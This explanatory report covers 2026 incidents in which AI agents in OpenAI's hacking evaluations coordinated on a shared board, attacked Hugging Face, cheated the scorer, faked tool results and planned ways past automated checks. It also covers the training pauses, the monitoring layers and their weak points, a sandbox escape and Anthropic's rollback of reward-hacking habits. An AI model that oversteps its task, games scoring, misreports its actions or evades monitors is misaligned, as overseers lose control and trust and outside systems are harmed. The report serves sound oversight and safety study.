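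OpenAI could remove any non-public information before publication. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish 30, and they paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used IM1. The investigators state that nothing OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise. They also acknowledge that they worried their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but call their answers preliminary and are less sure of them than they would be if the incident were small enough for people to read all the records.

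### What the agents did, and why

OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these tests. About 1,200 of them used the main board, where they had posted more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Most agents never found the board, but of 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in.

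OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, because they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task within hours of finding each other. The investigators had Sol label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' rollouts. The scorer was the main motive it assigned to about 60 per cent, and solutions or rollouts to about 30 per cent. The investigators did not check these labels carefully, and the two motives overlap, since other agents' rollouts might also contain clues about scoring.

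The investigators' explanation fits the other evidence better, because agents that already have the answers have little reason to steal them. It also suggests that telling the agents how OpenAI scored the test might have removed their motive, which better protection for the solutions would not have done. But telling them would also have encouraged them to submit the answers they had obtained by cheating.

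Some agents volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. A reviewer who read only one rollout might see an agent fail its task for no obvious reason and miss what other agents had learned from the failure. While it was active, one agent sent about 10 per cent of all the work assignments on the board, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it.

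Many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but such objections rarely changed what the agents did. One continued, giving as its reason "task impossible, peers doing it." There were exceptions. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, calling it social engineering, after which the agent that proposed it dropped the idea. Across all the rollouts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. Some saw no way to do so, which developers could fix by giving agents a reporting channel, but others thought it wasn't their job.

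At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including the attack's most important coordinators. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs, but neither report identifies it. OpenAI's security staff did not yet know about the attack. The stop probably slowed the attack more than any of OpenAI's safeguards did. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents a day later.

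### Trends in the training rollouts

OpenAI also searched millions of rollouts from training and evaluation for signs of misbehaviour in the agents' reasoning and actions. Besides the rise in probing mentioned earlier, it found that cheating had increased over the training runs that contributed to IM1. Agents mostly cheated by looking up answers on public websites or in the version history of code. In the run where OpenAI measured unauthorized communication between agents, the overall rate stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply.

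An invented example shows how both can be true.

| | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Rollouts with unauthorized communication | 100 (1%) | 100 (1%) |
| Serious cases among them | 2 | 20 |

An engineer who watches only the 1 per cent rate sees no change, even though serious cases have become ten times as common. Reading a random sample may not help much, because a sample of 1,000 rollouts would have about an 81 per cent chance of containing no serious case early in the run, and about a 12 per cent chance late in the run. It would be more effective to have a monitor pick out all the unauthorized communication and then sort it by severity, using definitions written before anyone looks at the results.

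OpenAI's trends are only reliable if its search caught the same share of cases throughout the run. If the model began to write more openly about other agents, the search would find more cases even if the model's behaviour had not changed. OpenAI also improved its search with hindsight, so it was better at finding behaviour like that in the Hugging Face incident than behaviour nobody had yet noticed. Hindsight did help OpenAI find earlier cases. According to its timeline, agents first wrote a file to the package server on 20 April, 18 days before the rollout that begins its main account.

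ExploitGym may contain more impossible tasks than the 198 unsolved ones that dominated the agents' message board. Wijk and colleagues report that ExploitGym's creators consider 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks, or about 270 to 360, impossible by the intended method. Either that estimate is too high, or some answers OpenAI counts as correct came from shortcuts its scoring program did not detect.

### Could the agents falsify the records?

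Both reviews depended on records from systems that the agents were trying to manipulate. OpenAI writes that agents sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and logs to fool the scorer. It adds that none of the agents' observed attempts to manipulate their tool records affected the logs that its graders and monitors see.

The outside report casts doubt on this. Wijk and colleagues found false tool results in at least 96 of the rollouts OpenAI gave them, about 7 per cent. In one test, an agent issued a command that should have printed "REAL", but the rollout shows "SPOOFTEST" as the result.

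Both statements could be true if OpenAI means only that no agent rewrote a log afterwards. These agents had interfered with the tools, so the log accurately recorded a tool's false reply. Similarly, if a bicycle-selling agent tampered with its list of offers, it could look up a rival bid that did not exist, and the log would show that bid. OpenAI may also have meant different logs from the ones it gave the investigators. It does not say which logs it meant, and a monitor reading the investigators' copies would have seen the false results, so its reassurance is incomplete at best.

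The damage was probably small. The agents had to take actions to prepare the deception, and the rollout recorded them. Every false result the investigators found was an obvious small test, and they found no subtler cases when they looked. But their first search for deception had missed all of these false results, and a later one missed those of the agent that founded the board. Agents also tried to change earlier entries in their rollouts, and the investigators saw no attempt succeed but could not rule out that one had.

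The records also had ordinary gaps. The software sometimes reset an agent's environment and deleted the latest part of its rollout. The investigators estimate that these deletions removed 3 to 4 per cent of the activity from the records. One agent found messages on the board that it had written but did not remember sending. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator control of the server. The agents could have changed old messages before the copy was made, though the investigators consider this unlikely.

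The rollouts also lacked times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them quickly enough. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. When they tested the method on about 139,000 known times, half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates are therefore fairly reliable for the order of the main events, but not for the exact sequence of some exchanges.

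The agents' reasoning was the most useful part of the record because they did not try to falsify it. They seem to have assumed that the scorer would not read it, and they openly described their plans to deceive the scorer. Both reviews found little sign that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers, although the agents often planned how to get past automated security checks.

### Would the newer monitor have alerted staff in time?

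The dates fit OpenAI's estimate that its newer monitoring system would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. The agents first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, so the system would have had to page staff before 04:38 on 10 July. The agents had reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July, which would have given the system about 52 hours of forbidden activity to detect, including an intrusion into another company's computing environment on 9 July.

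But the estimate was made with hindsight, and a monitor that detects an attack its designers have already studied may still miss a new one. OpenAI also does not say which action would have triggered the page, or how many other pages the system would have sent that week.

The number of other alerts matters because agents in ExploitGym are supposed to break into software, so a monitor is likely to raise more false alarms there than on ordinary work. In an invented example, 10,000 agents are running and 50 have found the board. A monitor with 90 per cent recall catches 45 of those 50. The last column assumes staff spend 30 minutes on each alert.

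| False-positive rate | False alerts | Share of alerts that are genuine | Staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 10 | 82% | 28 hours |
| 1% | about 100 | 31% | 72 hours |
| 5% | about 500 | 8% | 271 hours |

At the lowest false-positive rate, the board would be hard to miss. At 5 per cent, staff who followed OpenAI's rule of pausing whenever they could not dismiss an alert might have to stop the test constantly, and would be under pressure to relax the rule. OpenAI has not published the monitor's false-positive rate, so outsiders cannot tell which row is closest to it.

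### Would production safeguards have stopped the attack?

These evaluations lacked product safeguards such as classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. OpenAI says the classifiers would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues think they would probably also have blocked many of the actions in the attack, though they did not test this. However, the classifiers would have prevented the break-in largely by making the test impossible to run. Because they would have flagged the assigned task as well as the attack, a reviewer could not have used those flags to identify which agents had gone beyond their instructions.

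OpenAI saw attacks on infrastructure fall a hundredfold when it used its products' instructions and software. This result is more relevant because agents could still attempt the task, but OpenAI writes only that the tendency to attack infrastructure "can" drop this much. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents in July. Wijk and colleagues report that those instructions already told agents to use only the intended weakness. Without both sets of instructions, outsiders cannot tell what caused the fall.

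A hundredfold reduction would turn 700 attackers into seven, but one agent was enough to find the Hugging Face credentials and share them with the rest. A smaller group, though, might never have built up the shared tools and encouragement that drew so many agents in. OpenAI would have to run many agents together to find out, because testing one agent at a time does not show how they affect each other.

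OpenAI also tested its automatic reviewer, a model that checks an agent's riskier actions before they run, on rollouts from the incident. It reports that the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each rollout tested. Suppose "most" means 80 per cent and ten agents each try the same dangerous step. If the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance that at least one agent gets through is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent, while the chance that all ten go unflagged is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Such a reviewer would work poorly as a barrier but very well as an alarm, provided that someone stops the test when it flags an action. In practice its errors would not be independent, because the agents shared their methods and a trick that fooled the reviewer once would probably fool it again.

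The recorded rollouts also show only what agents did when nothing blocked them. When an action is blocked, an agent may give up or try another way. The long-horizon model disguised a credential after a scanner blocked it, and agents in the July attack often reasoned about how to get around automated checks.

### What a prospective test would require

To test these claims fairly, OpenAI would have to finalize the monitor's instructions and alert thresholds before trying it on incidents that nobody had used to design it. The wiki episode might be suitable, since those agents used a different channel and probably a different model. The test would also need harmless rollouts from the same kinds of work, including legitimate hacking exercises, because OpenAI could not calculate a false-positive rate from attacks alone. An outside group could withhold the correct labels until OpenAI had submitted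 the monitor's verdicts.

Catching a few incidents would not show that a monitor has high recall. If it catches all of *n* independent incidents, the 95 per cent lower confidence bound on its recall is roughly 1 − 3/*n*. Catching 20 out of 20 would show only that recall is probably above about 86 per cent, and a claim of 95 per cent would require catching about 60 out of 60. Copies of one attack by agents that share a message board would not count as independent incidents.

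OpenAI would also need to test the people who receive the alerts. It could place simulated attacks in running evaluations without warning the on-call staff, let the agents respond when a safeguard blocks them, and measure the time from the first forbidden action to the pause. Measuring up to the pause matters because a test that ended when staff were paged would have counted the alert of 27 June as a success.

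## OpenAI and Anthropic pause training: from alert to restart

In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice paused RL on its most capable models, and Anthropic paused part of its own RL. OpenAI first paused after its agents broke into Hugging Face over several days without anyone at OpenAI knowing. It paused again after a smaller escape, which a monitor flagged within 15 minutes.

### What stopped in August, and what continued

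After the July incident, OpenAI stopped using its frontier models (its most capable ones) in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the affected workloads one by one to decide which could resume. OpenAI says it acted immediately, but it did not completely stop the main model behind the attack until 25 July.

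On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It did so because of the break-in and because it had decided on 7 August that Astra, then unreleased, might have a critical level of hacking ability, the highest level in its risk framework. The company used the two weeks to strengthen its research environments, attack them in tests and extend its monitoring.

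The announcement and a report by Fortune (2026) show how much of the company's work the pause left alone.

| Activity | Status on 18 August |
|---|---|
| RL on the latest models meant for release | Paused for two weeks |
| The largest planned RL run | Still on hold |
| Astra training and evaluations | Some running under the strictest controls, many still paused |
| Smaller training runs and evaluations | Continuing |
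| Other research, and products for customers | Continuing |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says the largest run restarted on 28 August. Until then, the company used smaller runs to look for evidence that its models behaved as intended and that the safeguards worked. It moved safety research into the new environments first, which makes sense if a restart depends on the results.

OpenAI also set stricter rules for the environments. Untrusted code now has to run in stronger sandboxes, and the company began removing shared services like the package server that had hosted the agents' message board. It designed its new network controls so that a single compromised workload or service would not give an agent access to the internet. In August OpenAI had only started to apply these rules.

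### How the new monitoring works

From 7 August, the monitoring that OpenAI now required for its strongest models' RL and evaluations also covered every use of Astra with tools. By late October, it also covered most work with any model that OpenAI considered more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*.

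A careful reading of every rollout would cost too much, so the system starts with cheap checks and uses expensive ones only where something looks wrong. OpenAI described four layers in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains what each one does:

1. *Activation probes*, which are small classifiers, look for suspicious patterns in the numbers inside the model. OpenAI tunes them to miss as little as possible, at the price of many false alarms.
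2. A reviewer model reads the agent's recent messages, reasoning and tool use, looking for deception, unauthorized actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
3. An investigating agent examines anything the reviewer flags. It can read the rest of the rollout, check what the task was for and run code in a sandbox of its own.
4. For sensitive work, another automated investigation compares the rollout with network logs, records from the machines and earlier incidents. It then decides whether to alert a person.

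The fourth layer addresses a problem the ROME team encountered, when the explanation was split between its firewall and its rollouts. It also gives OpenAI a record that an agent cannot falsify just by writing misleading text in its own rollout.

OpenAI also sends the reviewer model a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes classify as harmless. This sample has a 5 per cent chance of including any single bad episode that the probes miss, but if they miss 20 episodes of the same kind, the chance of including at least one is about 64 per cent. Sampling is therefore useful for discovering blind spots in the probes but unreliable for stopping a particular agent. For frontier RL runs, OpenAI skips the probes and has the reviewer model read the agent's work at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarizes what it has done so far.

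Monitoring requires extra compute, estimated at roughly 20 per cent of the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varies widely between workloads. (Inference is the computing a model does to produce text or actions.) Suppose a training run uses 6,000 processors to generate rollouts and 4,000 to update the parameters. Monitoring would then need about 1,200 more processors, or 12 per cent of the 10,000 already in use. That is expensive, but a developer can plan for it, unlike a halt of unknown length.

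### Thirty minutes to alert, thirty to decide

Under the August system, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. If the alert concerned a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If they could not, OpenAI expected them to pause the activity.

In October, OpenAI was still working towards a maximum of 30 minutes between the reviewer model's checks. Even with that limit, in the worst case an agent could act for 30 minutes before a check, another 30 before the alert and another 30 while staff decide, so 90 minutes could pass before anyone began to stop it. The usual delay should be much shorter, as NDTV Profit reports that urgent alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes.

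The second limit matters mostly because of what happens if staff are still unsure when it expires. Suppose the monitors send 40 top-priority alerts, four of which are for real breaches. In half an hour, staff can rule out 30 of the 36 false alarms and confirm two of the four breaches.

| Rule | Real breaches paused | Real breaches left running | Needless pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause unless staff rule out a breach | 4 | 0 | 6 |
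| Pause only if staff confirm a breach | 2 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI chose the first rule. Its on-call staff had in effect followed the second rule in June, when they recognized the agents' message board and still advised against stopping the evaluation.

Accounts differ on whether a person has to start the pause. Fortune (2026) wrote in early September that an unresolved alert triggers an automatic pause, but the August announcement only says that staff are expected to pause the activity. By late October, some critical alerts could pause a workload automatically while staff investigated. An automatic pause removes the delay of waiting for staff and the temptation to let a valuable run finish, but false alarms interrupt training before anyone has checked them.

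OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the July incident. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. These times fit an escape late on 9 July much better than the internet access of 8 July, which came about 76 hours before the breach. OpenAI may define an escape differently, or the replay may have missed or left out nearly two days of earlier access. The September incident was a better test because the monitors had to detect an incident that happened after OpenAI designed them.

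### The escape of 20 September

On 20 September an agent in a training run reached the internet from an environment OpenAI had meant to isolate. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* attributes this to a configuration error in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent used its access to query an outside chatbot.

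Some wire reports, including NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, date the escape to 2 September. This is almost certainly a misprint, since OpenAI restarted training on 1 October and says the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI made the pause public only around 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had probed US government websites. Early coverage therefore linked the pause to that probing, but OpenAI later gave the escape as the reason.

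The monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, whereas detection had taken days in July. A person began to review the alert three minutes later. This happened during a live training run, and staff did not know that an incident was coming.

After a breach was flagged, the responder had to judge whether the agent had reached the internet and whether that justified stopping a run that may have been going for weeks. The August rule allowed up to 30 minutes for this. The decision should have been easier than the one in June, because an agent in an isolated environment has no legitimate reason to contact an outside chatbot, whereas agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack.

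A person or program then has to stop the run. Business Today notes that the run was still under way while staff investigated. NDTV Profit gives times for the alert and the review but not for the end of the run, which is when the risk ends. On 19 July, responders had taken about five and a half hours after the alert just to begin stopping the evaluation.

Stopping a large run is hard because it consists of many programs on many machines. If engineers halt the program that updates the parameters, the agents can keep acting in their sandboxes. Software that restarts failed jobs may bring back agents that staff have just stopped. If 5,000 agents each take one action every ten seconds, an hour's delay allows 1.8 million more actions. OpenAI improved both its monitoring and its shutdown systems before it restarted training.

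The escape also casts doubt on the August repairs. OpenAI had designed its network controls so that one compromised workload or service would not be enough to reach the internet, yet one configuration error gave the agent limited access. Either the new controls did not yet cover this run, or they did not work as intended. The monitor limited the consequences of the containment failure, as OpenAI had hoped.

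### Eleven days of repairs

OpenAI stopped the affected run, then halted all other training, evaluation and tool use involving its most capable models. This went further than the August pause, when smaller runs and evaluations continued, even though OpenAI has described nothing in September comparable to the attack on Hugging Face.

To find other weaknesses, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of the research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in the setup of OpenAI's services that let them leave their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. They also found ways to communicate across the barriers between tasks. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used data-compression tool. According to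 The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February but had not released a new version, because they did not know it was a security problem.

OpenAI fixed what the agents found. According to The Tribune, it also concluded that none of the ways they had found onto the internet was both trivial to use and easy to hide from its monitors. That conclusion does not rule out routes that take effort, or routes that the monitors would notice only after an agent had used them.

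The number of flaws found in such a test is a poor guide to how many remain, but comparing what different teams find can help. If one team finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, with six in common, the second team has found half of the flaws the first team found. If the teams worked independently, the second team has probably found about half of all flaws, which would make about 20 in total. Together the teams have found 16, so about four remain. But teams of similar models are likely to find and miss the same flaws, in which case the true number could be much higher. The estimate also assumes that the agents report everything they find. OpenAI has some reason to check this, since it uses these tests to contain models whose behaviour it does not yet trust.

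OpenAI resumed RL and the internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, after making the repairs and cutting training off from the live internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that models in development may not have finished their safety training, so the company cannot assume they will respect a boundary when told to. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) called training without live internet access the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

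Offline training would have kept agents from posting on the German wiki, but developers who want an agent to learn web research would have to supply stored pages or imitation websites instead of real ones. Offline training also would not stop agents from leaving notes for each other inside the company's network, where the package server had been. OpenAI continues to test whether agents it means to keep apart can contact each other.

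CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI said it had since patched those affecting its production safeguards, but CNA reports that the evaluators had not verified this.

### Anthropic pauses part of its RL

Anthropic paused training after incidents that occurred during evaluations rather than training. On 30 July the company disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three tests because an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another Claude model had taken unauthorized actions on the internet after the institute deliberately gave it access.

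Anthropic first paused its outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It then paused RL on those models in *environments* it considered higher-risk. An RL environment consists of a task, the tools the agent may use, and the program that scores the result. A run normally uses many environments, so a developer can remove some and keep training on the rest.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, says that this pause lasted several weeks. During that time, Anthropic built a classifier to detect agents that try to escape or probe their surroundings. The version for evaluations blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Simply ending the task during RL could teach the model to avoid detection, because being detected would reduce its reward. Anthropic therefore modified the RL version to avoid creating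 that incentive.

Most RL had resumed by 31 August. Some high-risk environments were still waiting for human review, and others for an improved classifier.

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible hacking ability | An agent in training reached the internet | Unauthorized access by models in evaluations |
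| What stopped | RL on models meant for release, and the largest planned run | RL, evaluations and tool use for the most capable models | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models |
| Length | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | 11 days | Several weeks, longer for some environments |
| Before the restart | Stronger environments and wider monitoring | Offline training, repairs, better monitoring and shutdown | A new classifier, with manual review of some environments |

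Withdrawing environments disrupts training less than stopping a run, but it works only if the developer knows which environments are dangerous. Anthropic had good reason to doubt that it knew, because by the spring it was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems such as impossible tasks and scoring programs that a model could cheat, and it reinstated those environments only after fixing them.

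Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about an environment as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the same weakness, because a responder who wrongly clears an alert also cancels the pause.

### What a restart leaves in the model

Pauses, stronger sandboxes and better monitors do not change an agent's parameters. They limit what it can do, but not what it will try to do. Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motivations will look for new holes. The September escape, a few weeks after OpenAI had begun its repairs, is consistent with her argument, although an agent may use an opening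 it comes across without a strong tendency to look for one.

When a monitor flags a rollout during RL, OpenAI deliberately leaves the reward unchanged and keeps the rollout in training, so its monitoring does not remove bad habits either. If the bicycle seller lies about a rival buyer and earns 40 dollars, the lie still scores +20 in the update, even if a monitor has caught it. OpenAI does this to avoid the obfuscation that Baker and colleagues observed. Its policy also lets training continue while investigations are under way.

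The policy keeps the monitor useful, but other measures have to correct the behaviour. OpenAI says it is improving its reward models to discourage unsafe behaviour and training its models to be more honest about their actions. Engineers can also repair the task or scoring program that rewarded the behaviour. Until they do, a model may keep learning behaviour that the company already knows is wrong.

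Anthropic has given a rare example of a developer rolling back training to remove learned habits. In February 2026, during RL for Mythos Preview, staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to earn a reward intended for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint that predated the behaviour, and changed the environments in which the model had learned these habits.

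Choosing which checkpoint to return to is the difficult part. Suppose engineers read 1,000 rollouts from each of four daily checkpoints and find such notes in 0, 4, 30 and 110 of them. They would naturally return to the first, though the habit may already have begun by then, because finding none in 1,000 rollouts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. If it had begun, less training would be needed to bring it back. It is even harder to tell when a habit began if it appears only in rare situations, such as when an agent finds a gap in its sandbox.

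Anthropic tested how much flawed environments matter by training a model on 80 real environments that models had cheated in or could cheat in. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to break out of its sandbox, attack other companies' systems and tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The comparison supports the view that rewarded cheating can lead to more serious misconduct. Because the experiment used only flawed environments, it does not show how much harm comes from the small share of them in an ordinary run. Anthropic thinks its public models did better because of its clean-up, but the experiment does not prove this.

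It is less clear how much of what its models learned OpenAI has removed. In August its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Mowshowitz, in thezvi, inferred that either the trouble extended beyond the models exposed to the agents' message board, or OpenAI had not returned its other models to earlier versions. If the trouble did extend beyond those models, returning to a checkpoint from before the message board would not be enough, because the tendency to cheat and probe would have other sources in training.

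### The price of pausing, and who sets it

OpenAI has not said how much training it lost to its pauses, but the dates allow a rough estimate. If both pauses affected the same models, those models lost 25 of the 73 days of RL between 20 July and 1 October, or about a third. The company could use some of the idle processors for other work, and Altman said it had shifted a lot of compute to alignment research and the new monitoring. Anthropic does not say how much training it lost. During a separate security effort that began in April, it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features.

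Critics still consider these sacrifices small. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a post on LessWrong, points out that neither company fully paused, and that what they did was far from the much broader and longer halt that the campaign group PauseAI demands. The post nevertheless calls the pauses substantial, because each company stopped the parts of its work that it could not trust. It considers Anthropic's RL pause more important than the company's break in hacking tests, and plausibly much more expensive.

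A narrow pause can be enough for a narrow problem. A DNS error calls for a repair and a search for similar errors, and 11 days may be long enough for both. But strengthening a network does not address a tendency to cheat that comes from many environments. The September pause stopped many activities, but most of the repairs OpenAI has described concern containment, monitoring and shutdown.

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, regards the August pause as a good sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that slowing down means companies giving themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than waiting for a fixed period. This is a sensible test, since a pause of two weeks or longer achieves little if the repairs are not ready when it ends.

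OpenAI and Anthropic each set their own standard and decided when they had met it. Axios saw no assurance that either would allow itself enough time, given market pressure. It also noted the recent departures of several leaders of OpenAI's safety work, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Both companies have since shown that they will accept some delay. By November OpenAI was also holding back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and requiring *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough for its next stage. Anthropic has called for a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to coordinate its pace, because a company that pauses alone cannot be sure its competitors will do the same.

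## Who can require a pause: company policies and laws

OpenAI and Anthropic paused training voluntarily in 2026. Both had written policies on dangerous models and were subject to laws on advanced AI in California and the European Union. None of those laws gave an official a clear power to halt a training run.

### What company policies promise

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for three kinds of ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. One way to reach Critical in hacking is to find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help.

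OpenAI writes that standard itself, so it can end the halt by finishing the document. The framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, but OpenAI decides whether they are sufficient. The threshold slowed Astra's development but did not stop it. OpenAI let some work on the model continue during the August pause, and on 1 September it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached Critical.

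OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends what safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions. Leaders who want to release a model on time can therefore overrule the people who advise caution. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, describe a similar case from months before the Hugging Face attack. Two employees emailed top executives to warn that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to keep the release on schedule. The employees are anonymous, but the reporters saw the messages.

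The halt rule also depends on a model's capabilities rather than its behaviour, so a model below Critical could escape from its sandbox repeatedly without triggering the rule. None of the thresholds mentions agents that coordinate with one another. The framework's closest reference is to "colluding with oversight models", which it lists among behaviours for further research. If a model at High or Critical shows that behaviour, OpenAI must design safeguards that withstand it, but doesn't have to stop.

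OpenAI acknowledged in August that it needed to go beyond this framework, and The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* describes a rewrite in progress. OpenAI appears not to have published a finished revision by early December.

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training whenever its safeguards were inadequate for its models' abilities. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic no longer promises to stop if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, the 2025 version sent high-risk cases to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board's members.

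Google DeepMind's policy requires a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. Internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council review and approve the plan, which does not have to include a halt. The thresholds, like OpenAI's, mostly describe what a single model can do. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all set conditions for halting development if safeguards fell short. Anthropic later withdrew such a condition, which shows how easily a company can do so.

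### Safety cases for training

On 29 September 2026, days after disclosing its second pause, OpenAI published the proposal *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Aviation and nuclear power regulators already use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had applied the idea to both developing AI models, including training, and releasing them.

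OpenAI wants a written case before an RL run starts. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes the company's guidelines as based on alignment, containment and monitoring. The last column of the table matches each of these to a failure earlier in 2026.

| What the case should show | Proposed evidence and safeguards | Earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not reward misconduct | Reviews of tasks and data, and graders that penalize cheating but cannot see the reasoning | Agents earned reward for taking over a machine |
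| Agents cannot get out | Attacks by recent checkpoints on the sandboxes and every service an agent could reach | Agents reached the internet through the package server |
| Staff will notice misconduct and stop it | A live monitor with high recall, records that nobody can alter, and automatic pauses | Responders advised against stopping on 27 June |

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the head of the research team or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would review a run's safety case, and each could veto the run. Managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI also wants to trace every use of a misaligned model's output, including as training data or grades for another model. Without that record, engineers could return the misaligned model to an earlier checkpoint but leave its misalignment in other models.

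Separate vetoes help if the reviewers notice different things. In a hypothetical example, each of three reviewers independently stops 60 per cent of unsafe runs and wrongly stops 10 per cent of safe ones. Together they stop about 94 per cent of the unsafe runs and 27 per cent of the safe ones. But if all three rely on the same document from the team that wants to train, they will tend to miss the same problems, so the extra reviewers will add much less.

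According to IT之家, a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That would not have helped in June, when responders answered the alert but let the evaluation continue, so OpenAI still needs its stricter August rule.

The main criticism of safety cases is that their authors start from the conclusion that the system is safe and then look for support. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, in which fourteen people died, found that the people preparing its safety case had widely assumed it was "safe anyway". With AI there is less independent evidence to correct such an assumption, because nobody has decades of operating records for a new model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the safety cases proposed by AI alignment researchers have significant limitations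 by the standards of established safety engineering.

OpenAI partly accepts this, calling safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitting that new abilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz says he thinks full adoption would put OpenAI far ahead of current practice but doubts it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of risks because it can omit those nobody has thought of. He also wants attempts at misconduct to count as incidents even if a safeguard blocks them, and he would give board members and technical staff a veto.

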